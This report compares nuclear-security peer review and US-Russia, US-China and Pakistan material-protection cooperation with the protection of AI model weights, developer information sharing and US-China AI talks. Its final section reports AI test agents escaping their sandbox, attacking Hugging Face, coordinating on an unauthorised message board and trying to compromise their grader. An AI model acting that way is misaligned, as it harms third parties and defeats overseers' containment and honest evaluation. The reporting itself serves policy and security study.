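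On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear power station, near Antwerp, opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine of reactor 4. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged. The reactor was not harmed, but it stayed shut until December. The saboteur almost certainly worked at the plant or had permission to be there, but investigators have never publicly identified a culprit.

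Belgium appears to have hosted its first IPPAS mission in November 2014, about three months after the sabotage at Doel. The case therefore does not seem to be evidence that a review failed, though some accounts treat Belgium as already reviewed at the time. An earlier review might not have prevented the sabotage either, because experts who visit for two weeks can recommend closer supervision of staff but cannot stay to carry it out.

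Afterwards, the operator installed more cameras and required people to enter some sensitive areas in pairs. In 2016 the government also sent soldiers to guard nuclear sites. By then terrorists had attacked Paris, and Belgian police had found that suspects linked to the attacks had secretly filmed the home of a senior employee at a nuclear research centre. Outsiders cannot tell which of these measures the IPPAS experts recommended. The sabotage and the terrorist threat would probably have led Belgium to tighten security even without foreign advice.

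Belgium has continued to improve its rules. NTI lists it as one of only 14 countries that require operators to assess their security culture, and one of five that have introduced training requirements on both insider and computer threats since 2020. Belgium also now requires computer security tests at nuclear facilities. But its score for protecting material from theft fell by five points between the 2023 and 2026 editions of the index, to 77 out of 100, probably in part because its stock of highly enriched uranium grew. The score also depends on how much material a country holds, so it can fall even as security rules improve.

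### What the NTI index measures

NTI has published its index since 2012. It released the latest edition, *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026), at the IAEA's General Conference with the British government's energy department. The index contains three rankings. The first ranks the 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material on how well they protect it from theft. The second ranks countries with little or no such material on their support for international efforts, since thieves could use their territory as a route or a hiding place. The third ranks 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities on how well they protect them against sabotage.

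NTI scores five subjects: the amount of material and number of sites, security measures, support for global norms, domestic laws and institutions, and the risk environment, such as corruption or armed conflict. The researchers mostly look at rules. For example, a country gets one point if it requires its nuclear facilities to have protection against computer attacks, and none if it doesn't. The researchers do not visit plants to see whether the protection works. When NTI launched the first edition, it warned that the index did not review the "guns, guards, and gates" at each facility.

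Some governments do not publish their security rules, so the researchers ask them to confirm or correct the initial scores. According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023), if a secretive country does not reply, the researchers may give it zero or use a substitute, such as the sophistication of its armed forces where soldiers guard the sites. NTI defends the low scores by arguing that secrecy reduces other countries' confidence. That makes sense in a measure of how much assurance a country gives its neighbours, but a country that does not reply may be better protected than its score suggests.

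Hosting a review directly raises a country's score. In the 2023 sabotage ranking, a country could earn up to 12 points for "international assurances", the steps that show outsiders it takes security seriously. An IPPAS mission counted for up to five points and other reviews for up to two. The rest came from publishing regulations and reports. For full IPPAS credit, NTI expects a country to host a mission every five years and publish a summary of the results.

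An IPPAS mission has little effect on a country's overall score. In the 2023 theft ranking, assurances made up 27% of the score for global norms, which made up 19% of the total, so assurances were worth about five points out of 100. If the theft ranking divides these points as the sabotage ranking does, a mission can add about two, even if the country ignores the experts' advice.

### A decade of slower progress

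*The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reported that scores improved substantially between 2012 and 2018, after which progress slowed markedly. In 2023 the median score of the countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security*. Eleven of the 22 countries lost points on international assurances. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom gained points in that category, both by hosting peer reviews.

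In the 2026 theft ranking, ten countries rose, eight fell and four stayed the same. The two countries with the most nuclear weapons fell the most. Russia lost seven points and the United States lost ten, the biggest drop for any country since the index began. NTI blames the end of important international cooperation, growing stocks of material and weaker oversight. It also says three American executive orders from 2025 undermined the nuclear regulator's independence.

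The American score fell even though the country had hosted its second IPPAS mission in early 2024 and received a favourable public summary. The mission may still have improved security at Sandia, but it could not protect the regulator from a later political decision. Pakistan's mission came too late for the 2026 edition but may add a point or two to the country's score in the next.

### Why a link between hosting and high scores would prove little

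If host countries had higher scores than others, that alone would not show that reviews work. Part of the difference would be automatic, because NTI awards points for hosting. A researcher could remove those points but would still face the larger problem that countries choose whether to invite a team, and those that do probably differ from the rest in other ways.

In a hypothetical group of 40 countries, half are well governed and score 85 for security, and half are poorly governed and score 55. The well-governed countries are more willing to host reviews, but the reviews have no effect on security.

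| | Hosted a review | Did not host |
|---|---|---|
| Well governed, score 85 | 16 countries | 4 countries |
| Poorly governed, score 55 | 4 countries | 16 countries |
| Average score | 79 | 61 |

The hosts score 18 points higher on average, although the reviews changed nothing. The difference would disappear if well-governed hosts were compared only with well-governed countries that did not host. Something similar could happen with the real index. NTI found that scores for protection against theft correlate well with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality and with how peaceful a country is. A capable regulator is likely to write good rules and be confident enough to show them to foreigners.

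Selection can also make reviews look less effective than they are. A government may invite experts because it has just had a break-in or found a serious weakness. Its sites may then compare poorly with those in countries that had no such problem, even if the review made them more secure.

Hosts also choose the scope of a mission. A country that shows reviewers one well-run reactor may improve that reactor further but not its other sites, and a national score could fail to reflect the change. Officials may also have already planned the improvement and invited the team to help persuade their finance ministry to pay for it. In that case the review might usefully speed up the improvement without having caused it.

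The IAEA could run a better test when more countries request missions than it can visit in a year. It could choose the order by lot and compare the early hosts with those still waiting. All of them would have requested a mission, so willingness to host could not explain any difference. Both groups would need to accept a common measure, such as the share of security equipment in working order, and the agency could keep individual results secret. But with only about four missions a year, collecting enough cases would take many years.

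### What critics object to

The most detailed criticism comes from *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016), a paper for the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation. Anita Nilsson had run the IAEA's nuclear security office, knew the review service well and wanted more of these reviews.

They object most to how little the public learns. The IAEA's press release usually gives the dates and the team leader's name but none of the findings. They conclude that the system provides no substantive information about the health or effectiveness of a country's security. They also point out that there are no clear criteria for choosing the experts and that nobody certifies them.

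Hosting a mission is voluntary, so the service can miss the places where a theft would matter most. By the end of 2024, 63 countries had hosted one, only about a third of the IAEA's members. Russia and India do not appear to be among them. Russia holds 193,000 kilograms of separated plutonium, the largest stock in the world according to NTI.

Follow-up missions are voluntary too, and a government that has ignored the advice has little reason to ask for one.

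IPPAS teams also do not normally review military material, and NTI has long estimated that more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material is outside civilian programmes. Soldiers often guard this material more heavily than any civilian site, as governments point out, but the activists who reached the uranium store at Y-12 had broken into a military site. Matthew Bunn, who wrote the guide to insider threats with Scott Sagan, has argued for years that security commitments should cover military as well as civilian stocks. He also wants countries to accept regular independent reviews and test their defences realistically.

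### Does confidentiality make hosts more honest?

Defenders of the present system reply that it works because it is confidential. An official may admit that three cameras have been broken since spring if she trusts the visitors to keep quiet, but if she expects to read her words in a newspaper, she will describe the plant's policy on broken cameras instead. Tiippana called the confidential exchange between Finnish and foreign experts one of the main benefits of IPPAS and said it was not available elsewhere.

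This argument is convincing for weaknesses at particular sites, but much less so for national laws and institutions, which are often public anyway. Nilsson and colleagues similarly consider most findings about a country's overall system suitable for a wider audience, but think details about a facility need protection.

By 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published review results about their national regulatory systems. The paper cites this as evidence that publication is possible and increases public confidence. It is harder to know whether publication made officials in those countries more guarded, and these three governments may have had less to hide than most. All three are among the 12 countries that NTI praises for driving progress in 2026. That could mean that openness improves security, or that governments with good security are more willing to be open.

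Publication could also do harm, because a government that knows its summary will be public may choose an easier site or argue harder over the wording of each recommendation. One solution is to agree before the mission which parts of the report the host will publish. Officials would then know what they could say in confidence, and the host could not read the report and then publish only the praise.

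### What became of the reform proposals

Nilsson and colleagues proposed making reviews a routine part of nuclear security, which they estimated would require about 20 missions a year. Each country with a nuclear programme would host a review about every five years, and countries with only strong radioactive sources about every ten. The IAEA would concentrate on national systems and leave most inspections of individual plants to national regulators. Nuclear operators could also compare arrangements with one another.

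Missions have been far less frequent than proposed. The IAEA had completed 74 by October 2016 and 112 by October 2026, or just under four a year, compared with an average of 3.6 a year over the previous twenty years. Even countries keen to host missions have not kept to the proposed schedule. Finland went ten years between its second and third missions, and the United States went eleven between its first and second.

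One obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. Each mission needs five to nine experts, so 20 missions a year would mean filling 100 to 180 places. A 2016 paper warned that there were nowhere near enough suitable experts, and proposed an international certification scheme and more training. Funding is another obstacle, because the IAEA's security work depends heavily on voluntary contributions.

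They also wanted the IAEA to develop a template for public summaries. The agency has made only partial progress, since its Good Practices Database and 2023 brochure leave out the experts' criticisms. It planned to publish guidelines in 2025 to help countries assess themselves before a mission, but its published plans for peer review did not include a standard summary. NTI has tried to encourage summaries by giving countries extra credit for them in its index, but a point or two is unlikely to persuade a government that fears embarrassment.

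Other proposals sought mutual assurance, in which countries give one another reasons to trust their security without revealing how it works. Nilsson and colleagues recommend studying aviation as a possible model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits aviation security in its member states and shares limited results with other governments. Under a nuclear version, governments could learn that a country had hosted a review and carried out the urgent recommendations, while the recommendations themselves stayed secret.

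According to the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, the Nuclear Security Summits promoted peer review and the sharing of good practice, and helped bring the Amendment to the Convention on physical protection into force. The countries that signed the 2014 joint statement promised to make wider use of IPPAS. But after the last summit in 2016, leaders no longer had a regular occasion at which they had to announce something.

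Many parties to the Convention have not submitted even a simple report that it already requires, on the laws that put it into effect. By the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, only 84 of the 165 parties had given the agency this information. Governments can again discuss regular reviews and public summaries at the Amendment's next review conference, due in 2027. They could start with the missing reports, which would require no visits and reveal no secrets.

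## Can rival states cooperate on security without exposing themselves?

Rival states can improve each other's security if they fear the same thieves and can keep military secrets out of the work. A state that hosts an IPPAS mission can turn away experts from countries it distrusts, but in the 1990s Russia let scientists from the United States, its main rival, help protect its plutonium. China and Pakistan later accepted more limited American help. AI is a harder case, because American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. By late November 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly put the protection of model weights on the agenda of their new AI dialogue.

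### How the laboratories began

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on a large scale in 1988, when each side measured the power of an underground nuclear test at the other's test site. They had to agree on instruments that would measure the explosion without revealing the design of the bomb. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The experiment also introduced people who would soon need to work together. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the heads of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited their American counterparts. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, travelled to Russia the same month.

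Russia then had about 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside its warheads. The Soviet Union had protected this material with closed cities, armed guards and fear of the police, and many plants kept poor records of it. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at an institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from it over several months. He took so little at a time that the institute mistook the thefts for normal production losses. The police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

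Formal talks between the governments moved slowly. Russia at first let the Americans work only at a plant that handled low-enriched uranium, which is not directly usable in a bomb. In 1994 the US Department of Energy allowed its laboratories to sign contracts directly with Russian institutes. Charles Curtis, who later proposed WINS, supported the programme as the department's under secretary. The Americans supplied money, equipment and methods, and the Russians did much of the design and installation at sites they already knew.

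Workers began with quick improvements, such as bricking up windows and fitting stronger doors. Later they added cameras, alarm stations, radiation detectors at the exits and computerised records of the material. A detector at the door and an exact inventory would have made Smirnov's thefts much harder.

### Disputes over access

The Department of Energy wanted its staff to see the work it was paying for. Russian officials worried that visitors would learn how much material a building held or what weapons work went on inside, and they complained that American laboratories did not offer Russians equal access. In 2001 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that Russia had kept American teams out of 104 of the 252 buildings that needed better protection.

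The United States and Russia confirmed some of the work without sending Americans into the sites. Russian staff sent photographs and videos of the installed equipment, and site directors certified in writing that it was in place. At other sites, Russia admitted small groups for short visits. This evidence was more useful for checking that American money had been spent as intended than for checking that the plutonium was secure, because a photograph can show that a steel door has been installed but not that the guards keep it locked.

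The Russian navy was more open than the civilian ministry that ran the weapons plants. It had a strong reason to act because thieves had stolen reactor fuel from its stores near Murmansk in 1993. The Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow laboratory that both the navy and the Americans trusted, managed much of the work. Americans eventually helped protect even nuclear warhead stores, because they could improve fences and alarms without examining what was inside.

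By autumn 2006 the United States had spent about $2.2 billion, according to a 2007 GAO report. The table breaks down this spending.

| Type of site | Spending | Reported as secured by autumn 2006 | Planned by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores of weapons-usable material, in Russia and other countries | About $1.3 billion | 175 buildings | 35 more buildings |
| Russian warhead sites | About $920 million | 62 sites | 35 more sites |

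GAO warned that the department counted a building as secured once it had received the quick improvements, even if more work was due. Russia was also still refusing access to two large sites. The totals therefore measure how much work the programme did but not how well the buildings would withstand a thief.

### What survived 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the US Department of Energy soon suspended many of its exchanges with Russian scientists. In December Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept almost no further joint security work in Russia from January 2015, as the *Boston Globe* reported that month. By then Russia could pay for its own guards and alarms, and its officials had long disliked being treated as aid recipients. Members of Congress had also become unwilling to fund the work.

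The fences, detectors, trained staff and better accounting rules remained. The two countries also continued to move Russian-supplied highly enriched uranium out of other countries' research reactors, and removed the last of Poland's in 2016. But American experts lost most of the visits that let them see whether Russian plants were maintaining the equipment. Broken sensors need spare parts and guards need retraining, so the value of the upgrades now depended on Russian budgets that outsiders could not check.

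The programme had started through friendships between scientists, but these could not keep it going when their governments quarrelled. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and non-proliferation. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's account (2026) mentions no revival of joint work against theft, and the United States had not published the agreement.

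### China and Pakistan

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together to protect nuclear material in the mid-1990s. In 1999 a US congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China denied it, but the laboratory programme ended. When the two governments resumed cooperation a few years later, they worked through China's civilian nuclear agency and left out the weapons laboratories.

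In 2011 the United States and China agreed to build a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. China paid for the building. Heyes (2012), in *An Assessment of the Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence*, records that the United States supplied funding and equipment. Staff can test sensors there and practise responding to an attack. At a purpose-built centre, an American instructor can explain how to place cameras around a store of nuclear material without learning where China has placed them around its own stores.

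The United States gave Pakistan similar help but learned even less about how Pakistan used it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons and material. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for Pakistani staff in the United States. Pakistan would not show the Americans where much of the equipment went. Its officers feared that the United States might one day try to seize the arsenal, which would be easier if it knew where the storage sites were.

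The governments also disagreed about which technology was safe to share. Permissive action links are devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared the basic designs of early versions with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, because these designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American officials decided not to give Pakistan later versions, partly because of legal limits on helping other countries with their weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

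Heyes considered Pakistan's own training centre, which the IAEA supported, a model for other countries, but he was less impressed by the evidence that such centres work. People he interviewed in several countries said the centres had done too little to measure the quality and effect of their training. A centre can count the guards it has trained, but a donor without access to the sites cannot see whether the guards do their jobs better afterwards.

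### Why these rivals could cooperate

The United States and Russia each wanted the other to prevent nuclear theft, since terrorists with a stolen Russian bomb could have attacked either country. Russia already had far more plutonium than it needed, so it had no reason to steal any from the Americans.

The partners could also keep security measures separate from military secrets. Cameras, detectors and accounting methods are much the same at a civilian reactor and a weapons plant, so they could share a method while hiding the site where it was used, although this left American auditors with less to check.

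Trust built before the crisis mattered most in Russia, where scientists who had met in 1988 could start work within months of the Soviet collapse. The Pakistani programme began with much less trust, so rivals seem able to cooperate without it if they accept equipment deliveries and training courses in place of site visits.

The closest precedent for AI is the breakdown in 1999 of US-Chinese cooperation on protecting nuclear material. The United States suspected China of stealing warhead designs, which are more like model weights than plutonium is. The cooperation had little to do with the alleged theft, but the accusation stopped it for several years.

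### When the rival is the suspected thief

In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create its K3 model, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's government rejects such accusations as groundless, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

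A company can distil a rival's model by collecting its answers through ordinary customer accounts and training on them, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation. A developer that suspects a foreign rival of doing this is unlikely to tell that rival how it detects suspicious accounts. It has even more reason to keep quiet about its defences against the most capable states, at RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5, since the officials who received these details might work with the attackers.

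Rival states also have unequal interests in protecting weights. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have published the weights of their main models and so have less to protect. Russia in the 1990s, by contrast, was worried about its own plutonium. China may see little benefit in a joint effort that would mainly protect American companies, unless its own developers start keeping their best models closed.

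The United States and China still have some enemies in common. Criminals could use a stolen model to defraud people in either country, and terrorists could ask it for help with a biological weapon. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and chief American negotiator, wanted the two governments to agree on how to handle AI agents that nobody controls, as well as cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. The two governments already work together against some criminals. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November that their cooperation on drugs and online fraud had brought results and could go further.

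Rival states can reasonably share defences against ordinary criminals, roughly up to SL3, because those criminals threaten them all. A state's hackers would learn nothing new from advice to use multifactor login or keep weights off laptops. Warnings about a particular criminal group are riskier, because some hackers work both for a state and for their own profit, so a warning shared with that state could reach the group. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several Chinese men with hacking more than 100 companies and organisations, and said that one of them had boasted of his connections to China's Ministry of State Security.

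### What the 2025 paper proposes for weights

Bucknall and colleagues examine four possible areas of cooperation on AI safety: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, research infrastructure, and evaluations of models. For each area they ask whether working with a rival would:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities in general
- help the rival catch up
- reveal sensitive information
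- give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw

They judge verification and protocols less difficult than the other two. They treat the security of model weights as part of protocols, and accept that each company must keep its own security measures confidential. Governments and companies could still develop common standards for protecting weights. They might do joint research on cryptography suited to very large models, or agree how AI systems should connect to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. They might also find ways for outsiders to check that a company has suitable protection without access to the weights.

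The main precedent for security cooperation between rival states is encryption. Countries have agreed on international standards for cryptographic modules, and each builds its own systems to meet them. A rival can read the standards without being able to decrypt another country's files, because a good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key.

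Much of weight security depends on details that would help an attacker. If he learns which employees can approve a large data transfer, for example, he knows whom to bribe. Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation on protocols as low-risk largely because protocols record what all the parties already know. That is true of basic measures, but RAND judged that SL5 would require new hardware, so joint work at that level would create knowledge that one side might lack. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that cooperation must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

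Its proposal for outside checks has a similar difficulty. The paper cites nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent, but those inspections do not test a site's defences, which a check on weight protection would have to examine. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that verification inspectors in a data centre could learn what security systems it uses. An inspector from a third country or a jointly approved laboratory might reduce the risk, but a developer would still have to trust that inspector not to reveal what they learned.

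### The dialogue announced in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but the talks could also expose American vulnerabilities to China.

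Early American plans came close to security cooperation between companies. According to The Korea Times, the United States suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. The United States also wanted to raise accusations of distillation, which would have made theft a complaint rather than an area of cooperation.

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held talks in New York on 20 September. Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. China's government confirmed both but called the former an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com staff, quotes the two statements, neither of which mentions model weights.

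Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use the planned channel between the two countries would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either one. He said both governments would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

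On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the same kind of exchange used in nuclear security, but it concerns safety testing, and he did not mention protecting model weights.

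Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account refers more generally to guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control. Reports from the following days focus on the two presidents and do not establish whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips, and China objected.

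There is no public sign that officials discussed the security of model weights, though they may have done so in private. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow. Such talks can still be useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency, much as the scientists of 1988 had met before the Soviet collapse.

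The incident channel could even help after a theft of model weights. If criminals stole a model that could help design a biological weapon, an American warning might lead Chinese police to look for copies in China. But the company might not know who stole the model. If it suspected the Chinese state, it would probably want its government to stay silent, because a warning would reveal that the company had detected the theft.

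## What do AI developers already share about security?

Leading AI developers warn one another about people who misuse their models or try to copy them, but they appear to share much less about how they protect their weights. The main private channel is voluntary and links six American companies. Since the summer of 2026, several developers have also promised to let outsiders examine their work, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

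These promises concern tests of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will help someone make a biological weapon, rather than checks on how well the developer protects it from theft. Checking that protection would mean finding out who can reach the weights and whether anyone would notice a copy being taken. A thief could still copy a model that had passed every behavioural test. The two subjects overlap when an agent escapes from the computers meant to contain it, because it might then reach the weights through the developer's network.

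### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety and security of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

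- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways to get round a model's safeguards
- threats, including the people and methods behind attempts to gain unauthorised access to models
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons

A Frontier Model Forum member that caught hackers looking for its model weights could warn the other members, but the public doesn't know whether any member has done so. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols among the things members had shared.

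Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only for safety and security, such as repairing their own systems or preparing for an attack, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Without that limit, a company that described a worrying new ability of its model might help a competitor build it. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures.

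The terms of the agreement are private too. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that without the full text, outsiders could not tell how the members would enforce it, or whether they would. The IAEA also keeps its mission reports secret, but it publishes its mission guidelines, so outsiders at least know what reviewers must do with their notes.

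The Forum argues that companies will share less if warning a competitor can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It wants to keep informal sharing separate from incident reports, which a company sends to an authority after a defined event. Defenders of confidential IPPAS missions make a similar argument. But a channel that protects companies when they speak openly also protects a company that shares nothing, and a voluntary agreement gives the other members little power to make it share.

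The Frontier Model Forum publishes general security advice for AI developers. Its *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024) recommends that developers encrypt their model weights, require at least two administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. The Forum drew these practices from members' publications and from discussions with their security experts, much as WINS builds a guide from a workshop. It promised later briefs on practices unique to frontier models. Its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes briefs on AI for cyber defence, the copying of models through their outputs, and security for AI agents. None of the titles is specifically about protecting weights, though members may have exchanged more detailed advice in private.

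The Forum has also recently drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that make a model more useful for cyberattacks, and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, for how much capability it adds, how widely it works, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. A common scale could help a company decide which warning to act on first, but it doesn't measure how close someone has come to stealing a model's weights.

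The Frontier Model Forum already knows people who could advise on preventing theft. In 2025 it held workshops on AI and nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that participants discussed whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, for example by combining scattered public facts into a plan of attack. They did not consider what AI companies might learn from how nuclear plants guard their material. A future workshop could cover that question with many of the same experts.

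### Warnings about attempts to copy models

Three of the Forum's members have gone further by working together against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service.

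AI developers have good reason to share information about suspicious accounts, because a distiller can spread its questions over many of them. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary customers. If Anthropic and Google compared a few suspicious accounts and found the same payment details behind them, both would have better grounds for closing the accounts, without either describing how it stores its weights.

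The US government supports this kind of exchange. In a memo on 23 April, the White House science office promised to encourage wider sharing among American developers and to help them detect unauthorised extraction, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The Next Web adds that the government promised to share intelligence with the companies. In the memo, Michael Kratsios blamed foreign entities based mainly in China for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).

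Six weeks after the memo, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the companies still needed clearer guidance on which security information they could share under competition and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

### Guidance and warnings from governments

American and British agencies have published voluntary advice on AI security, none of which gives an agency power to inspect developers. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart led work on guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partners, including the British centre, advised organisations that run AI systems to isolate the models' weights, for example in a tightly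 restricted part of the network. The British government added a code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025.

Also in January 2025, CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, released a playbook on how companies, federal agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about threats to AI systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the Trump administration relies heavily on such cooperation, which a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information makes possible. CNAS also cites a cyberattack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. Companies may therefore see an attack before the government does, and intelligence agencies may know about attackers the companies haven't noticed.

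Outsiders can learn little about private threat briefings. Meserole testified that many frontier developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models. In May 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended that agencies extend voluntary threat detection to the infrastructure that holds frontier weights, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*. This suggests that existing government help did not fully cover this infrastructure, which thieves would most want to reach.

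The United States also plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Similar centres already collect warnings from companies in banking, energy and other industries and pass them on to members. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the project to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber director's office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre's membership and rules were still undecided, so companies could not yet tell who would see their warnings.

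Meserole urged policymakers in June to strengthen existing channels rather than create a new centre, because companies already trust those channels. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, had made a similar argument. Meserole's organisation and IT-ISAC both run channels that a new centre might compete with, but WINS and the Russian-American laboratories also found that new members need time to build trust.

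Companies are also starting their own schemes. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance's plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. OpenAI and more than 130 other companies have called for a coordinated response to security threats that AI makes possible, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. These efforts focus more on attacks that use AI than on the theft of AI models.

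### Writing a standard for SL5

Work on specifying SL5, RAND's highest security level, is further along than work on building facilities that meet it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives developers a public text to work from, but publishing it did not oblige anyone to build what it describes.

In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), some RAND researchers argue that AI companies will spend too little on security, partly because each bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromises its systems. They want the US government to do much of the work of securing AI, through a national effort lasting two to three years. It would start with small pilot facilities and then build a full-scale, government-owned secure data centre costing tens of billions of dollars.

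Two of their proposals resemble nuclear practice. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage mock attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception and software flaws unknown to the makers, and companies would have to fix critical problems quickly. The government would also speed up security clearances for key company staff so they could read classified warnings. The mock attacks would reveal more about a developer's security than any behavioural test in use today, but the results would have to stay secret, as they do at nuclear sites.

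### What developers published after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

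Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, also published reports. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and that their activity seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the grading worked rather than stealing the answers.

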